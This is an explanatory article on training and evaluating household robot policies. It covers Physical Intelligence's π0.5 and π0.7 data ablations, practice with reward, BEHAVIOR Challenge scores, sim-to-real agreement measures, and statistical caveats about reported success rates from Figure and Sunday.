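The 104-location model had no training data from the test homes, but it did about as well as a control model that did. For these chores, training in varied locations had therefore removed most of the disadvantage of working in a new home. This is a rough judgement, because each model had only about 40 trials, too few to rule out a modest difference.

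The comparison also suggests that unfamiliar surroundings did not cause most of the remaining failures, since experience in the same homes barely helped. The robot still had trouble with awkward cabinets, spills hidden behind its own arm, and choosing its next step. For example, it sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. Some failures did come from unfamiliar features of the home, such as drawer handles.

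In Physical Intelligence's tests, models trained only on mobile-robot data did much worse than models that also learned from the other sources. This was true of both a model trained on data from the 104 training locations and one trained on data from the test homes themselves.

Leaving out one source at a time gives some idea of what each contributed. In one test, the robot faced five objects and had to put the one named in the instruction into a drawer. The new kinds of object included a funnel, a pill bottle and safety goggles. Physical Intelligence reports these results:

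| Training data | Familiar kinds of object: success | New kinds: chose the right object | New kinds: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| No web data | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| No laboratory robots | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| No fixed arms in homes | 57% | 33% | 31% |

Web data made almost no difference with familiar kinds of object but added 20 percentage points with new ones, probably because web images show far more kinds of object than a robot meets in 100 homes. Recordings from fixed arms helped most. Without them, the robot chose the right new object only 33% of the time, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. The success rate was higher with new objects, but the two tests used different items, so this doesn't mean new objects were easier in general.

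Removing a source reduces both the amount of data and its variety, so these results can't show which mattered more. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects using Physical Intelligence's newer model. They trained one version without the 20% of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. Both versions had the same amount of data, but the one without the most varied data did much worse on short tasks it had not been trained to do.

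### Learning from failures and mixed-quality recordings

Developers often discard clumsy demonstrations because a policy may copy them. Ai and colleagues kept them, along with recordings of failed attempts and of earlier models' runs, and labelled each recording with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is in use, the program sets these labels to high speed, top quality and no mistakes.

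They tested the labels by training eight models on laundry demonstrations. Four were trained with labels, on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of the recordings. The other four were trained on the same sets without labels. With labels, performance kept improving as the data grew, even though the average quality of the data fell. Without labels, adding the worse recordings could lower performance. Poor demonstrations can therefore help, provided the model can distinguish them from good ones.

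### New instructions, and an air fryer

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. The robot received 14 sequences of three to six instructions, and its score was the share of instructions it followed correctly. π0.7 scored much higher than π0.5.

The testers also reversed familiar chores. The training data showed robots putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and they asked for the opposite. Earlier models tended to do the usual job, much like the simulated robots that fetched soup when asked for tomato sauce. π0.7 followed the new instruction far more often. To move food from a microwave back to a fridge, it needed a second model that generated pictures of what each step should achieve.

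A harder test was to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. Physical Intelligence's model announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes a robot that made several false starts and finished only part of the job when given a single instruction. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, such as opening the air fryer. The company then used these spoken steps to train a policy that chose the next step automatically, so the robot could load the air fryer without a coach, and nobody had to demonstrate the movements.

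According to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup*, a researcher named Shi said that the success rate in an early air-fryer experiment rose from 5% to 95% after about half an hour spent improving the instructions. If rewording alone produced that gain, the model already had most of the necessary skills, but the first instructions didn't elicit them. However, this was an interview remark about one early experiment. The team refined the wording for that particular task, so a household using its own words might get a much lower success rate.

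### Did the robot solve a new task or repeat an old one?

Physical Intelligence searched its training data for similar recordings and found two in which a robot closed an air fryer, plus others in DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. The company calls these "quite different" from what its robot did. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this because a DROID clip shows an arm opening an air-fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task as putting in a sweet potato.

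Ai and colleagues concede that nobody can be sure which tasks are new in such a large collection, and that the model may mostly be "remixing" skills from other situations. But they argue that recombining familiar skills is what compositional generalisation means, and that the practical benefit is similar either way, because a user can ask for a new task without anyone collecting data for it.

This answer is reasonable for someone who only wants to cook a sweet potato, but it is less helpful for predicting what the robot will do with another appliance. If success depends on a close match in the data, the robot may fail with a bread maker that appears in no recording. The experiment that removed the most varied data doesn't show whether close matches are necessary, because varied data also contains more of them. A better test would remove every air-fryer recording, retrain the model and try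 the task again, although retraining such a large model is expensive.

Shirt folding is a clearer test because the company knows which robots it used to collect folding data. It had recorded folding mostly on small, light arms and never on its pair of large industrial arms. People operating the small arms often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. With the large arms, π0.7 instead gripped the shirt from directly above, which suited those arms better, so it was doing more than replaying the recorded movements.

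Ten expert operators, with an average of 375 hours of experience across all the company's types of robot, also tried to fold a shirt with the large arms for the first time. Each made three attempts. Their reported success rate was 80.6%, compared with 80% for π0.7, although no whole number of successes in 30 attempts gives 80.6%. The operators would probably have improved with practice. The shirt also started flat on the table, which is easier than pulling it from a crumpled pile as Sunday's robot did.

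Across all their experiments, Ai and colleagues report success rates often over 90% for familiar tasks and 60–80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Varied data has made robots much more adaptable, but they still succeed less often at new tasks.

### Recordings of people

People can film themselves doing chores in far more homes than a company could visit with robots, but it is difficult to turn their movements into something a robot can use. Lin and colleagues' hand-held gripper helps because it records a gripper's path instead of a human hand's. Software reconstructs that path from the recording, and about 90% of the team's demonstrations were usable. Sunday's sensor-equipped gloves also record movement directly.

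Ordinary video of people can also help. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) trained models on human and robot data together, then tested them in four kinds of situation that appeared only in the human data. Adding the human data nearly doubled performance, but only if the model had already trained on a wide enough variety of robots, scenes and tasks. The researchers argue that varied pretraining leads the model to represent a hand and a gripper doing the same job in similar ways, so what it learns from one carries over to the other.

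Figure's results suggest that recordings of people can also provide this benefit. Pretraining on them raised Helix 2.5's success rate in new homes nearly sevenfold, even though its pretraining included no varied robot data. Sunday's robot also improved a great deal. Both companies compared their models with ones that had no such pretraining, so a developer who already has plenty of robot data should expect a smaller gain, perhaps closer to the doubling that Kareer and colleagues found.

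Helix 2.5 still failed nearly half its trials, so broad training data doesn't guarantee reliability. Videos of people contain few examples of how to recover from a robot's mistakes.

### Practice with correction and reward

A policy that only imitates can at best match its demonstrations. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) use a method called Recap to let robots improve through practice after the usual training on demonstrations.

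1. The robot attempts the task repeatedly. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and may take control to correct a mistake.
2. A second neural network learns from these recordings to estimate how much longer the robot will need to finish.
3. The program compares the estimates before and after each short run of movements and labels the movements according to whether they helped.
4. Engineers retrain the policy on all the recordings, including the failures, with these labels attached. When the robot works, the program asks for movements of the helpful kind.

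Suppose the network estimates that a shirt will take another 40 seconds to fold. The robot works for 5 seconds, and the estimate falls to 30. The estimate fell by 5 seconds more than the time spent, so these movements have an "advantage" of +5 seconds. If the robot drops a sleeve instead and the estimate rises to 50, the advantage is 40 − 50 − 5 = −15 seconds. The policy can learn from both cases without copying the second. Advantages are much like the quality labels in π0.7, except that a network assigns them to individual movements.

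On some of the hardest tasks, practice roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of successes per hour. Halving failures would raise an 80% success rate to 90%, or a 90% rate to 95%. The robots also made espresso for 13 hours straight and assembled boxes used for packaging in a factory.

A robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. This shows that skills improved by practice can carry over to another place, but one long run is much weaker evidence than a count of good and bad folds across many homes. An uninterrupted run can also include badly folded garments.

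To avoid some of the slow work of practising every chore separately, Ai and colleagues added recordings from the robots' practice to the training data for π0.7, a general model. π0.7 then roughly matched the specialised models at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, and was faster at boxes and the hardest laundry. A version trained without recordings of robots' own attempts did worse on all of these tasks. One robot's practice can therefore make a general model more reliable, at least on the chores that robot practised.

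For new tasks, Ai and colleagues suggest more coaching or letting the robot practise. In a home, someone would have to judge the attempts, step in when necessary and put up with the failures. Judging by the π0.5 comparison, a robot might gain little from more demonstrations in a particular kitchen once it has trained in enough others. Practising in that kitchen could still help if it corrected the robot's own mistakes, such as repeatedly opening and closing the same drawer.

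## Do scores in simulated household tests predict performance in real homes?

Researchers test household robots more often in simulated houses than in real ones, which are harder to arrange. Figure, for example, had to rent 30 homes to test one model. The most widely reported results from such simulations appear in Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index. The chapter's highlights contrast an 89.4% success rate on RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, with success in "only 12% of real household tasks". News reports restated the 12% as an 88% failure rate, as in eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*.

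The 12% is the winning team's result in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition held entirely in a simulator. The chapter's robotics section correctly describes both benchmarks as simulations, but the highlights, which Stanford HAI repeats on its website, describe the household tasks as real. The 12% is also a share of attempts, not of tasks. The challenge had 50 tasks with ten hidden test versions of each, so the winner's 12.4% means 62 successes in 500 attempts.

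The two figures therefore compare short tasks with long ones, not a laboratory with a home. RLBench's 18 tasks include picking up objects, stacking items and operating simple mechanisms. The chores in the 2025 challenge took a person controlling the simulated robot more than six and a half minutes on average. That difference in length could produce a drop this large even if homes were no harder than laboratories. Suppose, as a simplification, that a chore has 19 steps and a robot succeeds at each one 89.4% of the time, independently of the others. It would then finish the chore 0.894¹⁹ = 12% of the time.

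### What BEHAVIOR-1K measures

BEHAVIOR-1K is a collection of 1,000 simulated activities, chosen from surveys that asked people what they wanted robots to do. The yearly BEHAVIOR Challenge uses some of these activities. In 2026 it had 100 tasks in seven simulated houses and supplied 20,000 demonstrations, which people recorded by controlling the simulated robot. The robot has two arms and a movable torso on a wheeled base. It may have to search several rooms, open cupboards, and cook, slice or wipe things.

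The simulator tracks the exact state of every object, so it can check a list of goal conditions, such as whether each item of food is in the right cupboard. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) gives the scoring rule. An attempt that meets every condition within the time limit is a full success and scores 1. Any other attempt scores the fraction of conditions it met. The average of these scores, called the Q-score, determines the ranking.

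A robot can earn a high Q-score, like the points that Physical Intelligence awarded, without finishing its task. A²-MEAS, a system described in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), scored 0.84 at storing food but finished the task in only one of ten attempts.

Which team ranks higher can also depend on the measure. For the published test versions of the 2025 tasks, BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* lists NVIDIA's team as succeeding in 14.4% of attempts and the eventual winner in 11.2%, but the winner had the higher Q-score, 0.26 against 0.18.

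### From 12% to 41% in a year

Scores rose quickly in 2026. Huawei's Noah team won the challenge, according to NetEase's *踢开具身Scaling的另一扇门* (2026). *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-place system. The table compares that system with A²-MEAS and with Robot Learning Collective, which won in 2025 and came ninth in 2026.

| Test | System | Q-score | Full success |
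|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, hidden versions of 50 tasks | Robot Learning Collective | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2026, hidden versions of 100 tasks | He and colleagues | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 2026, hidden versions of 100 tasks | A²-MEAS | 0.498 | 32.1% |
| 2026, published versions of 100 tasks | A²-MEAS | 0.641 | 45.4% |
| 2026, published versions of 100 tasks | Robot Learning Collective | 0.446 | 27.3% |

The two years' scores are not strictly comparable, because half the 2026 tasks were new and the time limit fell from twice the average human time to one and a half times. But the original 50 tasks remained, and on those Robot Learning Collective (Larchenko and colleagues) raised the Q-score of its learned policy from 0.260 to 0.371. The team put most of its effort into training the policy for longer. The "88% failure" figure was therefore badly out of date within a year, even as a description of the benchmark.

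Some of the progress came from general-purpose AI models. Larchenko and colleagues gave 14 tasks on which their policy was weak to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which controlled the robot through software tools. Its average Q-score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the policy. In another system, described by He and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra completed 37% of the 100 tasks with one attempt at each. Preparation and execution together took more than 400 minutes per task. That may be acceptable in a simulator, which can pause while the model computes, but in a real home a frying pan would keep heating during the delay.

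A²-MEAS's score fell from 45.4% to 32.1% on the hidden test, even though the simulator was the same. Its developers attribute the drop to the hidden test's memory limit, which forced them to use a much smaller model to supervise the robot. The smaller model can't explain the whole drop, because their action policy without any supervising model also fell, from 40.6% on the published versions to 31.0% on the hidden ones.

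One likely cause of the drop is that, for the published versions, the developers chose a model and settings separately for each task. If three settings each have a true success rate of 40% and each is tried ten times, the best result will average about 53% by luck alone. He and colleagues had no such drop, scoring 40.9% in their own tests and 41.2% in the official one.

An average over 100 tasks is also a poor guide to performance in any particular household, because the benchmark weights every task equally and most families rarely need some of them, such as laying floor tiles. A²-MEAS made microwave popcorn and laid floor tiles successfully in all ten attempts at each, but cooked bacon in only two of ten and never made a pizza.

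### How to check a simulated test against reality

To find out whether a simulated test predicts real performance, researchers run the same policies on the same tasks in both settings. They can then compare how the policies rank and how often they succeed in each setting. A simulator can match the real rankings well but the real success rates badly, or the reverse.

Let sᵢ be the success rate of policy i in simulation and rᵢ its rate on the real robot, with s̄ and r̄ the averages over all policies. The Pearson correlation is

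Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²).

The Pearson correlation equals 1 when the points (sᵢ, rᵢ) lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever its slope and intercept. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their rates, so it equals 1 whenever the policies rank in the same order in simulation and in reality.

A rank violation occurs when the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order. Its size is the difference between their real success rates, so swapping two nearly equal policies counts for little. The mean maximum rank violation is each policy's largest violation, averaged over all policies, and lower is better.

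Here are three invented policies, tested on a real robot and in two simulators.

| | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 60% | 95% | 58% |
| Policy B | 40% | 85% | 33% |
| Policy C | 30% | 80% | 37% |
| Pearson correlation with reality | | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Spearman correlation with reality | | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | | 0 points | 6.7 points |
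| Average error in the success rate | | 43.3 points | 5.3 points |

Simulator X is perfect by every measure of agreement except the last. It would pick the best policy, but its 80% success rate for policy C is far higher than the real one. Simulator Y ranks B and C in the wrong order, but its success rates are much closer to the real ones.

An engineer could use these paired results to correct simulator X's scores by doubling each one and subtracting 130 points, but the correction might not hold for another task. Jin and colleagues' best policy stacked bowls almost as successfully in reality as in simulation but lost most of its success with a hammer, so no single reduction in score would fit both tasks.

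### SIMPLER, PolaRiS and RoboLab

SIMPLER, released in 2024, was an early attempt to use a matching simulator to test policies trained on real robots. Its developers recreated the scenes of existing real-world tests, placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, and tuned the simulated arm to move like the real one. They introduced the mean maximum rank violation, which measures how badly a simulator misranks policies, and found strong agreement between simulated and real results for policies such as Google's RT-1. However, the tests covered only a few short tasks, such as picking up a drink can or closing a drawer, in carefully matched scenes.

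PolaRiS, from late 2025, reduces the work by building a simulated scene from a short video of a real one. The policies also get a little training on simulated data so that the remaining visual differences don't impair their performance. Its developers report closer agreement with real trials than earlier simulated benchmarks achieved. Each scene still takes about an hour to produce, according to *RoboLab*, so testing in hundreds of rooms would take a lot of effort.

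RoboLab, which NVIDIA researchers presented in July 2026, has 120 tabletop tasks set in new simulated scenes rather than copies of particular rooms. It tests policies trained only on DROID, a public collection of real robot recordings. The policies can't have memorised the test scenes because they never trained in the simulator. Each policy attempted every task ten times.

| Policy | Full success | Average partial score |
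|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 0.43 |
| π0-FAST | 15.5% | 0.27 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 7.2% | 0.17 |
| π0 | 5.0% | 0.12 |
| PaliGemma | 3.4% | 0.10 |

The researchers compared RoboLab's results with ratings from RoboArena, in which people at different sites watch two policies on a real robot and choose the better one without knowing which is which. RoboArena converts these choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Four of the five policies had a RoboArena rating, and they ranked in the same order in RoboLab (Spearman correlation 1.00). The Pearson correlation was 0.68.

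The matching rankings are encouraging but weak evidence. A random ranking of four policies would match one time in 24. Sorting the policies by age would also have given the same order, because PaliGemma, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 came out in that sequence between July 2024 and April 2025, and each is better than the one before. A harder test would compare policies of similar age and quality, which are the ones developers usually have to choose between.

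An Elo rating reflects how often people prefer one policy to another, so even perfect agreement with RoboArena wouldn't show that π0.5 succeeds 28% of the time on real tables. *RoboLab* leaves testing for agreement on individual tasks to later work.

### Using a simulator to find weaknesses

RoboLab's sensitivity analysis tests which conditions make a policy fail. It varies one kind of condition at a time in two easy tasks, putting a banana in a bowl and putting a banana and a cube in a bowl.

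| What varied | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the light | 96.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Strong shadows | 100% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Background | 85.0% | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Object positions, 10 cm range | 95.0% | 55.0% | 22.5% |
| Object positions, 30 cm range | 62.5% | 35.0% | 17.5% |
| Position of the external camera | 85.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Position of the wrist camera | 60.0% | 25.0% | 10.0% |

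The high success rates under unusual lighting belong mainly to the two newer policies, since π0 failed every time there were strong shadows.

The researchers then worked backwards from the results. If θ stands for a condition such as the camera's displacement, Bayes' rule gives

p(θ | success) ∝ p(success | θ) × p(θ).

A neural network estimates the distribution of conditions among the successful attempts. If the distribution for a condition is much narrower than the range tested, the policy depends heavily on that condition. Successes clustered tightly around the wrist camera's normal position. They were most common when objects were about half a metre from the robot's base, probably because the arm reaches that distance most easily.

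An engineer could use this to decide what to check on a real robot or which demonstrations to record next. The broad pattern seems plausible, because the real robot's performance in Xie and colleagues' tests also fell far more with a new camera angle than with new lighting. But a simulator can reveal only the weaknesses it can reproduce. RoboLab's tasks involve rigid objects on a table, so it wouldn't reveal that a policy loses its grip on a duvet.

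RoboLab also records mistakes that don't affect the final result. In one successful attempt, the robot dropped a milk jug too early and put an orange in the bin by mistake before finishing the job. Similarly, *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) counts failures that the official BEHAVIOR score leaves out. Many of these mistakes would matter in a home, where dropping an open jug could spill milk.

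### When tests become too easy or too familiar

A benchmark is saturated when the best policies all score so highly that their scores no longer show which is better. RLBench is close to this point, as scores have risen from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4%. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated test of two-armed robots, several systems now succeed 93% to 96% of the time. If two policies both reach 95%, one may be much better than the other at harder tasks.

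The policy behind A²-MEAS succeeded in 94% of simulated RoboTwin trials, and π0.5 in 80%. On a separate set of 12 real tabletop tasks, their success rates were 58% and 27%. The order was the same, but both rates were far lower, and the gap between the policies was about twice as wide. The comparison doesn't validate RoboTwin, because the tasks and training differed, but it does show that a 94% success rate on one set of tasks is a poor guide to performance on another.

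High scores can also come from training on data very close to the test. RLBench, for example, provides 100 demonstrations of each task. LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus exposed the same weakness in the older LIBERO benchmark by changing its scenes.

BEHAVIOR has much more varied chores, but its policies still get 200 demonstrations of every task they are tested on. Robot Learning Collective notes that the hidden test consists of further versions of the same tasks. The whole 2026 challenge takes place in seven houses, so the houses are hardly unfamiliar either. A good score shows that a policy can learn a long chore from many examples, but not that it can do the chore in a new home.

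Some systems practise versions of the test tasks beforehand. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), AI agents make 128 practice attempts at each of six BEHAVIOR tasks, guided by pictures of a successful attempt. They then write and run a control program for the test versions. This is a reasonable way to study learning by trial and error, but few households would accept 100 failed attempts at a task such as packing books.

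### What a simulated score is good for

Simulated tests are most useful for comparing policies during development. A²-MEAS reports that 1,000 BEHAVIOR attempts can be run in about 18 hours on eight graphics processors. The same attempts would take about 140 hours on a real robot, plus the time to put everything back after each one. Every policy can also start from identical conditions. If one version finishes far more chores than another, it is probably worth testing on a real robot first, especially if earlier comparisons in that simulator matched real results.

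Nobody has measured how BEHAVIOR scores relate to performance in real homes, so the scores could overestimate or underestimate a robot's success rate there. Real homes could be harder because their layouts are new, they contain cloth and clutter that simulators reproduce poorly, and nobody has recorded 200 demonstrations in them. They could also be easier, because a family might only want its laundry folded and might not mind if that took twice as long as a person would take.

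Results in real homes vary just as much with the job. In 2026, Figure's robot completed 56% of its chores in unfamiliar homes and Sunday's folded 99.1% of its garments, while the second-best system in the BEHAVIOR Challenge finished 41.2% of its simulated attempts. As a prediction of the real results, that simulated score would have been about 15 percentage points too low for Figure's robot and 58 too low for Sunday's.

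## How should a success rate reported for a few tasks be read?

Every success rate depends partly on luck. If Figure ran another 420 trials with the same robot in the same 30 homes, the robot would almost certainly not finish exactly 237 chores again. With few trials, the effect of luck can be large. The rate also depends on whether a trial involved one towel or four, whether anyone could help, and who picked the chores.

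### How much could be luck?

Suppose a robot puts a cup in the sink in 9 of 10 trials. A robot with a true success rate of only 60% would do at least that well about once in every 22 sets of ten trials, so 60% is unlikely but still possible. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. One common version, the Wilson interval, contains every rate p for which

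|k/n − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n),

where k is the number of successes and n the number of trials. The square root is the standard deviation of the observed rate, which measures how far it typically strays from the true one. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations. With p = 0.6 and ten trials, the right-hand side is 0.304. The observed rate of 0.9 is 0.3 away, so 60% is just inside the interval.

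| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cup in the sink, 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| Figure, all chores, 237 of 420 | 56% | 52% to 61% |
| Figure, tidying toys, 56 of 140 | 40% | 32% to 48% |
| Sunday, all garments, 778 of 785 | 99.1% | 98.2% to 99.6% |
| Sunday, blouses, 18 of 19 | 94.7% | 75% to 99% |

Sunday's overall rate is precise, but its single failure in 19 blouses fits a true failure rate of anywhere from about 1% to 25%.

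NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* uses a more cautious method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is usually a little wider. If a robot succeeds in 90% of 70 trials, the interval is 80.5% to 95.9%. At the same success rate over 1,030 trials, the interval is 88.0% to 91.8%. That is about a quarter as wide, with nearly fifteen times as many trials, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials.

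Comparing two robots takes more trials than many people expect. If two robots both have a true success rate of 80% and each makes ten attempts, their scores will differ by two or more successes about 39% of the time. So a score of 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10 is very weak evidence that the first robot is better. According to NVIDIA, most published benchmarks run too few trials to compare two policies properly.

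### Repeated trials in the same home

The intervals above assume independent trials, in which the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances in the next. Trials in the same home usually aren't independent. If the bed is against a wall, it is there in every trial, so a robot that has already failed twice in that bedroom is more likely to fail again. Another trial in the same room therefore adds less information than a trial in a new room.

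Statisticians describe this with a within-home correlation, ρ, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between homes. It is 0 if every home is equally hard, and 1 if the robot always succeeds in some homes and always fails in the others. With m trials in each home, N trials carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Figure ran 420 trials in 30 homes, or 14 per home on average. If ρ is 0.1, they carry the information of 420/2.3, or about 183 independent trials, and the interval widens from 52–61% to 49–63%.

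The value of 0.1 is a moderate assumption. It means that the robot's true success rate in a given home typically differs from the average across homes by about 16 percentage points.

Adding homes improves the estimate of the success rate more than adding trials in the same homes. With the same correlation, 420 trials spread over 60 homes would give about as much information as 263 independent trials. In 30 homes, no number of trials could give more information than 300 independent trials.

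Sunday reports a standard error of 0.3 percentage points for its 99.1% success rate, which matches the usual formula for 785 independent attempts. IT之家 reports that Tony Zhao said the company tested ACT-2 in employees' homes and Airbnb rentals, but the published results aren't broken down by home. If the attempts had come from ten homes, with a correlation of 0.1 between attempts in the same home, they would be only as informative as about 90 independent attempts. The confidence interval would run from about 94% to almost 100%. The data would still show that the robot is good at folding, but not that it fails less than 2% of the time.

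### What a perfect score can prove

A robot that never fails in a test may still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails each independent trial with probability q, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when q is about 3/n. The true failure rate could therefore plausibly be as high as 3/n after n trials without a failure, a result known as the rule of three.

Memo folded all 46 polo shirts in Sunday's test, but by this rule it might still fail with up to 6.5% of polo shirts. A score of 50 out of 50 in the pretraining experiment is compatible with a 6% failure rate. The robots had no hardware faults in 20 households during the autumn trial, but about one household in seven might still have a breakdown over a similar period.

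A developer needs about 300 trials without a failure to show a success rate of at least 99%, and about 3,000 to show 99.9%. At its average speed, Memo would take 116 hours to fold 3,000 garments. A single failure would raise the requirement for 99.9% to about 4,700 trials, and repeating trials in the same homes would raise it further. Claims of 99.9% reliability therefore deserve little confidence unless they come with a count of several thousand trials.

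### One garment or a whole load?

Sunday counts single garments, but a household is more likely to care about whole loads. In the autumn trial, the average folding mission had about 15 garments. If each one succeeds 99.1% of the time and failures are independent, the chance of folding all 15 is

0.991¹⁵ = 87%.

About one load in eight would then contain at least one failure. This estimate is fairly reliable even if the failures aren't independent. At worst, every failure falls in a different load, which leaves 86.6% of loads without a failure. If failures cluster, for example because one basket is full of difficult blouses, that percentage will be higher.

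Reversing the same calculation converts Figure's whole-chore success rates into rates per item. The robot folded all four towels in 62% of its trials, which works out to about 89% per towel (the fourth root of 0.62).

| Figure's chore | Success rate for the whole chore | Items or parts | Implied rate for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 62% | 4 towels | 89% |
| Making a bed | 67% | 2 pillows and 2 sides of the duvet | 91% |
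| Tidying toys | 40% | About 14 toys | 94% |

Tidying had the lowest success rate of the three chores but the highest implied success rate per item. Its score was low largely because the robot had many chances to fail.

These per-item rates depend more on the assumption of independence than the estimate for Sunday's loads does. If the robot failed with just one towel in every failed trial, the true success rate per towel would be 91%. If it failed with all four, the rate would be 62%. Both cases are consistent with Figure's total count of successful trials.

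The gap between the two companies' headline rates narrows slightly when both are for four items in a row. At 99.1% per garment, Memo would fold four garments in a row about 96% of the time, compared with 62% for Figure's robot with four towels. The tests still differ, because Figure's robot had to put the towels in a basket and had a time limit of three minutes per towel.

A time limit could lower Sunday's success rate. In its published timings, the slowest tenth of successful folds took more than about 3 minutes 14 seconds, so counting every fold over three minutes as a failure would have dropped the success rate below 90%. The effect would be much smaller if the robot had 12 minutes for any four garments, because quick folds would make up for slow ones. A robot trained to meet a deadline might also work faster.

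The companies also judge folds differently. Figure grades towels by the distance between their corners, according to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, while Sunday deducts stars for several kinds of flaw. Sunday's robot may well be the better folder, but a fair comparison would require both robots to fold the same items under the same rules.

### How often did people help?

Sunday reported that 99.8% of task time involved no teleoperation, but that figure doesn't show how many of the 121 missions needed help. If each mission lasted 36 minutes, consistent with the speed measured in July, remote staff would have controlled the robots for nearly nine minutes in total.

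| Average length of an intervention | Number of interventions | Missions with help, if no mission needed it twice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes 50 seconds | 3 | 2% |
| 1 minute | 9 | 7% |
| 15 seconds | 34 | 28% |

All three rows fit the published figures, since Sunday says only that interventions averaged less than three minutes. The share of missions that received help could also be under 1%, if all the help went to one difficult mission.

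The percentage of time that robots need help is useful for working out staffing. At 0.2%, one operator could in theory look after 500 robots, if no two needed help at once. A resident would probably care more about how often the robot got stuck, or how often a stranger had to look through its cameras. Reporting the number of missions finished without any help would address those concerns directly.

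The result also depends on when people intervene. Before the trial, Zhao said that remote staff would step in only when users needed help, and compared this to the support Waymo gives its self-driving cars. In Figure's test, people stepped in for safety, and any trial in which they did so counted as a failure.

### How scoring rules change the result

Partial credit helps developers find faults, and NVIDIA recommends reporting it alongside a pass-or-fail result. But a partial-credit score can be far higher than the share of jobs finished, as with the points awarded to π0.5. If Figure's robot puts each toy away 94% of the time, it would score about 94% under partial credit on the chore it completed in only 40% of trials.

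Quality standards can have a similarly large effect on the success rate. Sunday counts folds with small flaws as successes, and 99.1% of attempts passed. If only five-star folds counted, the rate would be about 73%. Some households might want the stricter standard for shirts but not for pyjamas.

Time limits also restrict how many times a robot can retry. A robot that grasps a towel correctly 60% of the time will succeed within three independent tries 94% of the time, but will score 60% if it only has time for one. Retries are reasonable, since people drop things too, but the reported speed should include the time spent on retries.

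Before each trial, someone also has to return the room to a suitable starting state, so the robot doesn't have to deal with the effects of its earlier mistakes. If it knocks a toy under the sofa, a person puts the toy back in the open for the next trial. In daily use, the toy stays under the sofa until the robot or a person gets it out.

Developers can inflate a success rate by testing several checkpoints and reporting the best score. They can avoid this by choosing a checkpoint in one set of homes and testing it in another. Sunday and Figure both say they used no data from the test homes to choose their models.

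### What a video can show

A video shows that a robot completed a task at least once, but not how many attempts came before. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts for its four-minute Helix 02 video.

The robot performs 61 actions in that video, which could have come from a robot that succeeds at each action 95% of the time or one that succeeds 99.9% of the time. At 95%, the robot would finish the whole sequence in about 4% of attempts, and the company would need about 23 tries on average to film one clean run. At 99.9%, it would finish 94% of runs.

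Longer recordings are better evidence if the company doesn't choose which parts to show. Adcock posted four hours of footage from the 30 homes. If an average trial lasted five minutes, all 420 took 35 hours and the footage covers about a ninth of the test. Sunday released videos of all its evaluation attempts, so outsiders can check whether they agree with its scores, although they have to trust that the company included every attempt.

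Editing can also hide a robot's speed. Rivière and Denain had trouble estimating how fast one robot put earphones into their case because the video sped up by varying amounts. The robot seemed to them at least three times slower than a person.

### Why three chores can't predict a fourth

Figure tested three chores in 30 homes, so it has some evidence about how performance varies between homes but very little about how it varies between chores. Running each chore a thousand times would measure performance on those three more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the robot could do a different chore, such as loading a dishwasher.

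Suppose, generously, that Figure had picked its three chores at random from everything a household might want. Their success rates were 40%, 62% and 67%, and the usual formula for predicting one more value from three gives

56% ± 72 percentage points.

The range for a fourth chore therefore runs from below 0% to above 100%, which means that three rates rule out nothing.

Figure deliberately chose chores that combine perception, walking, handling and the use of both hands, according to 腾讯科技. They are a demanding test of the whole robot, but not necessarily typical of housework. None of them involves hot food, breakable dishes or an appliance with unfamiliar controls. In the simulated BEHAVIOR test, a single system's success rate ranged from 100% for microwave popcorn to zero for pizza, so large differences between chores are quite possible.

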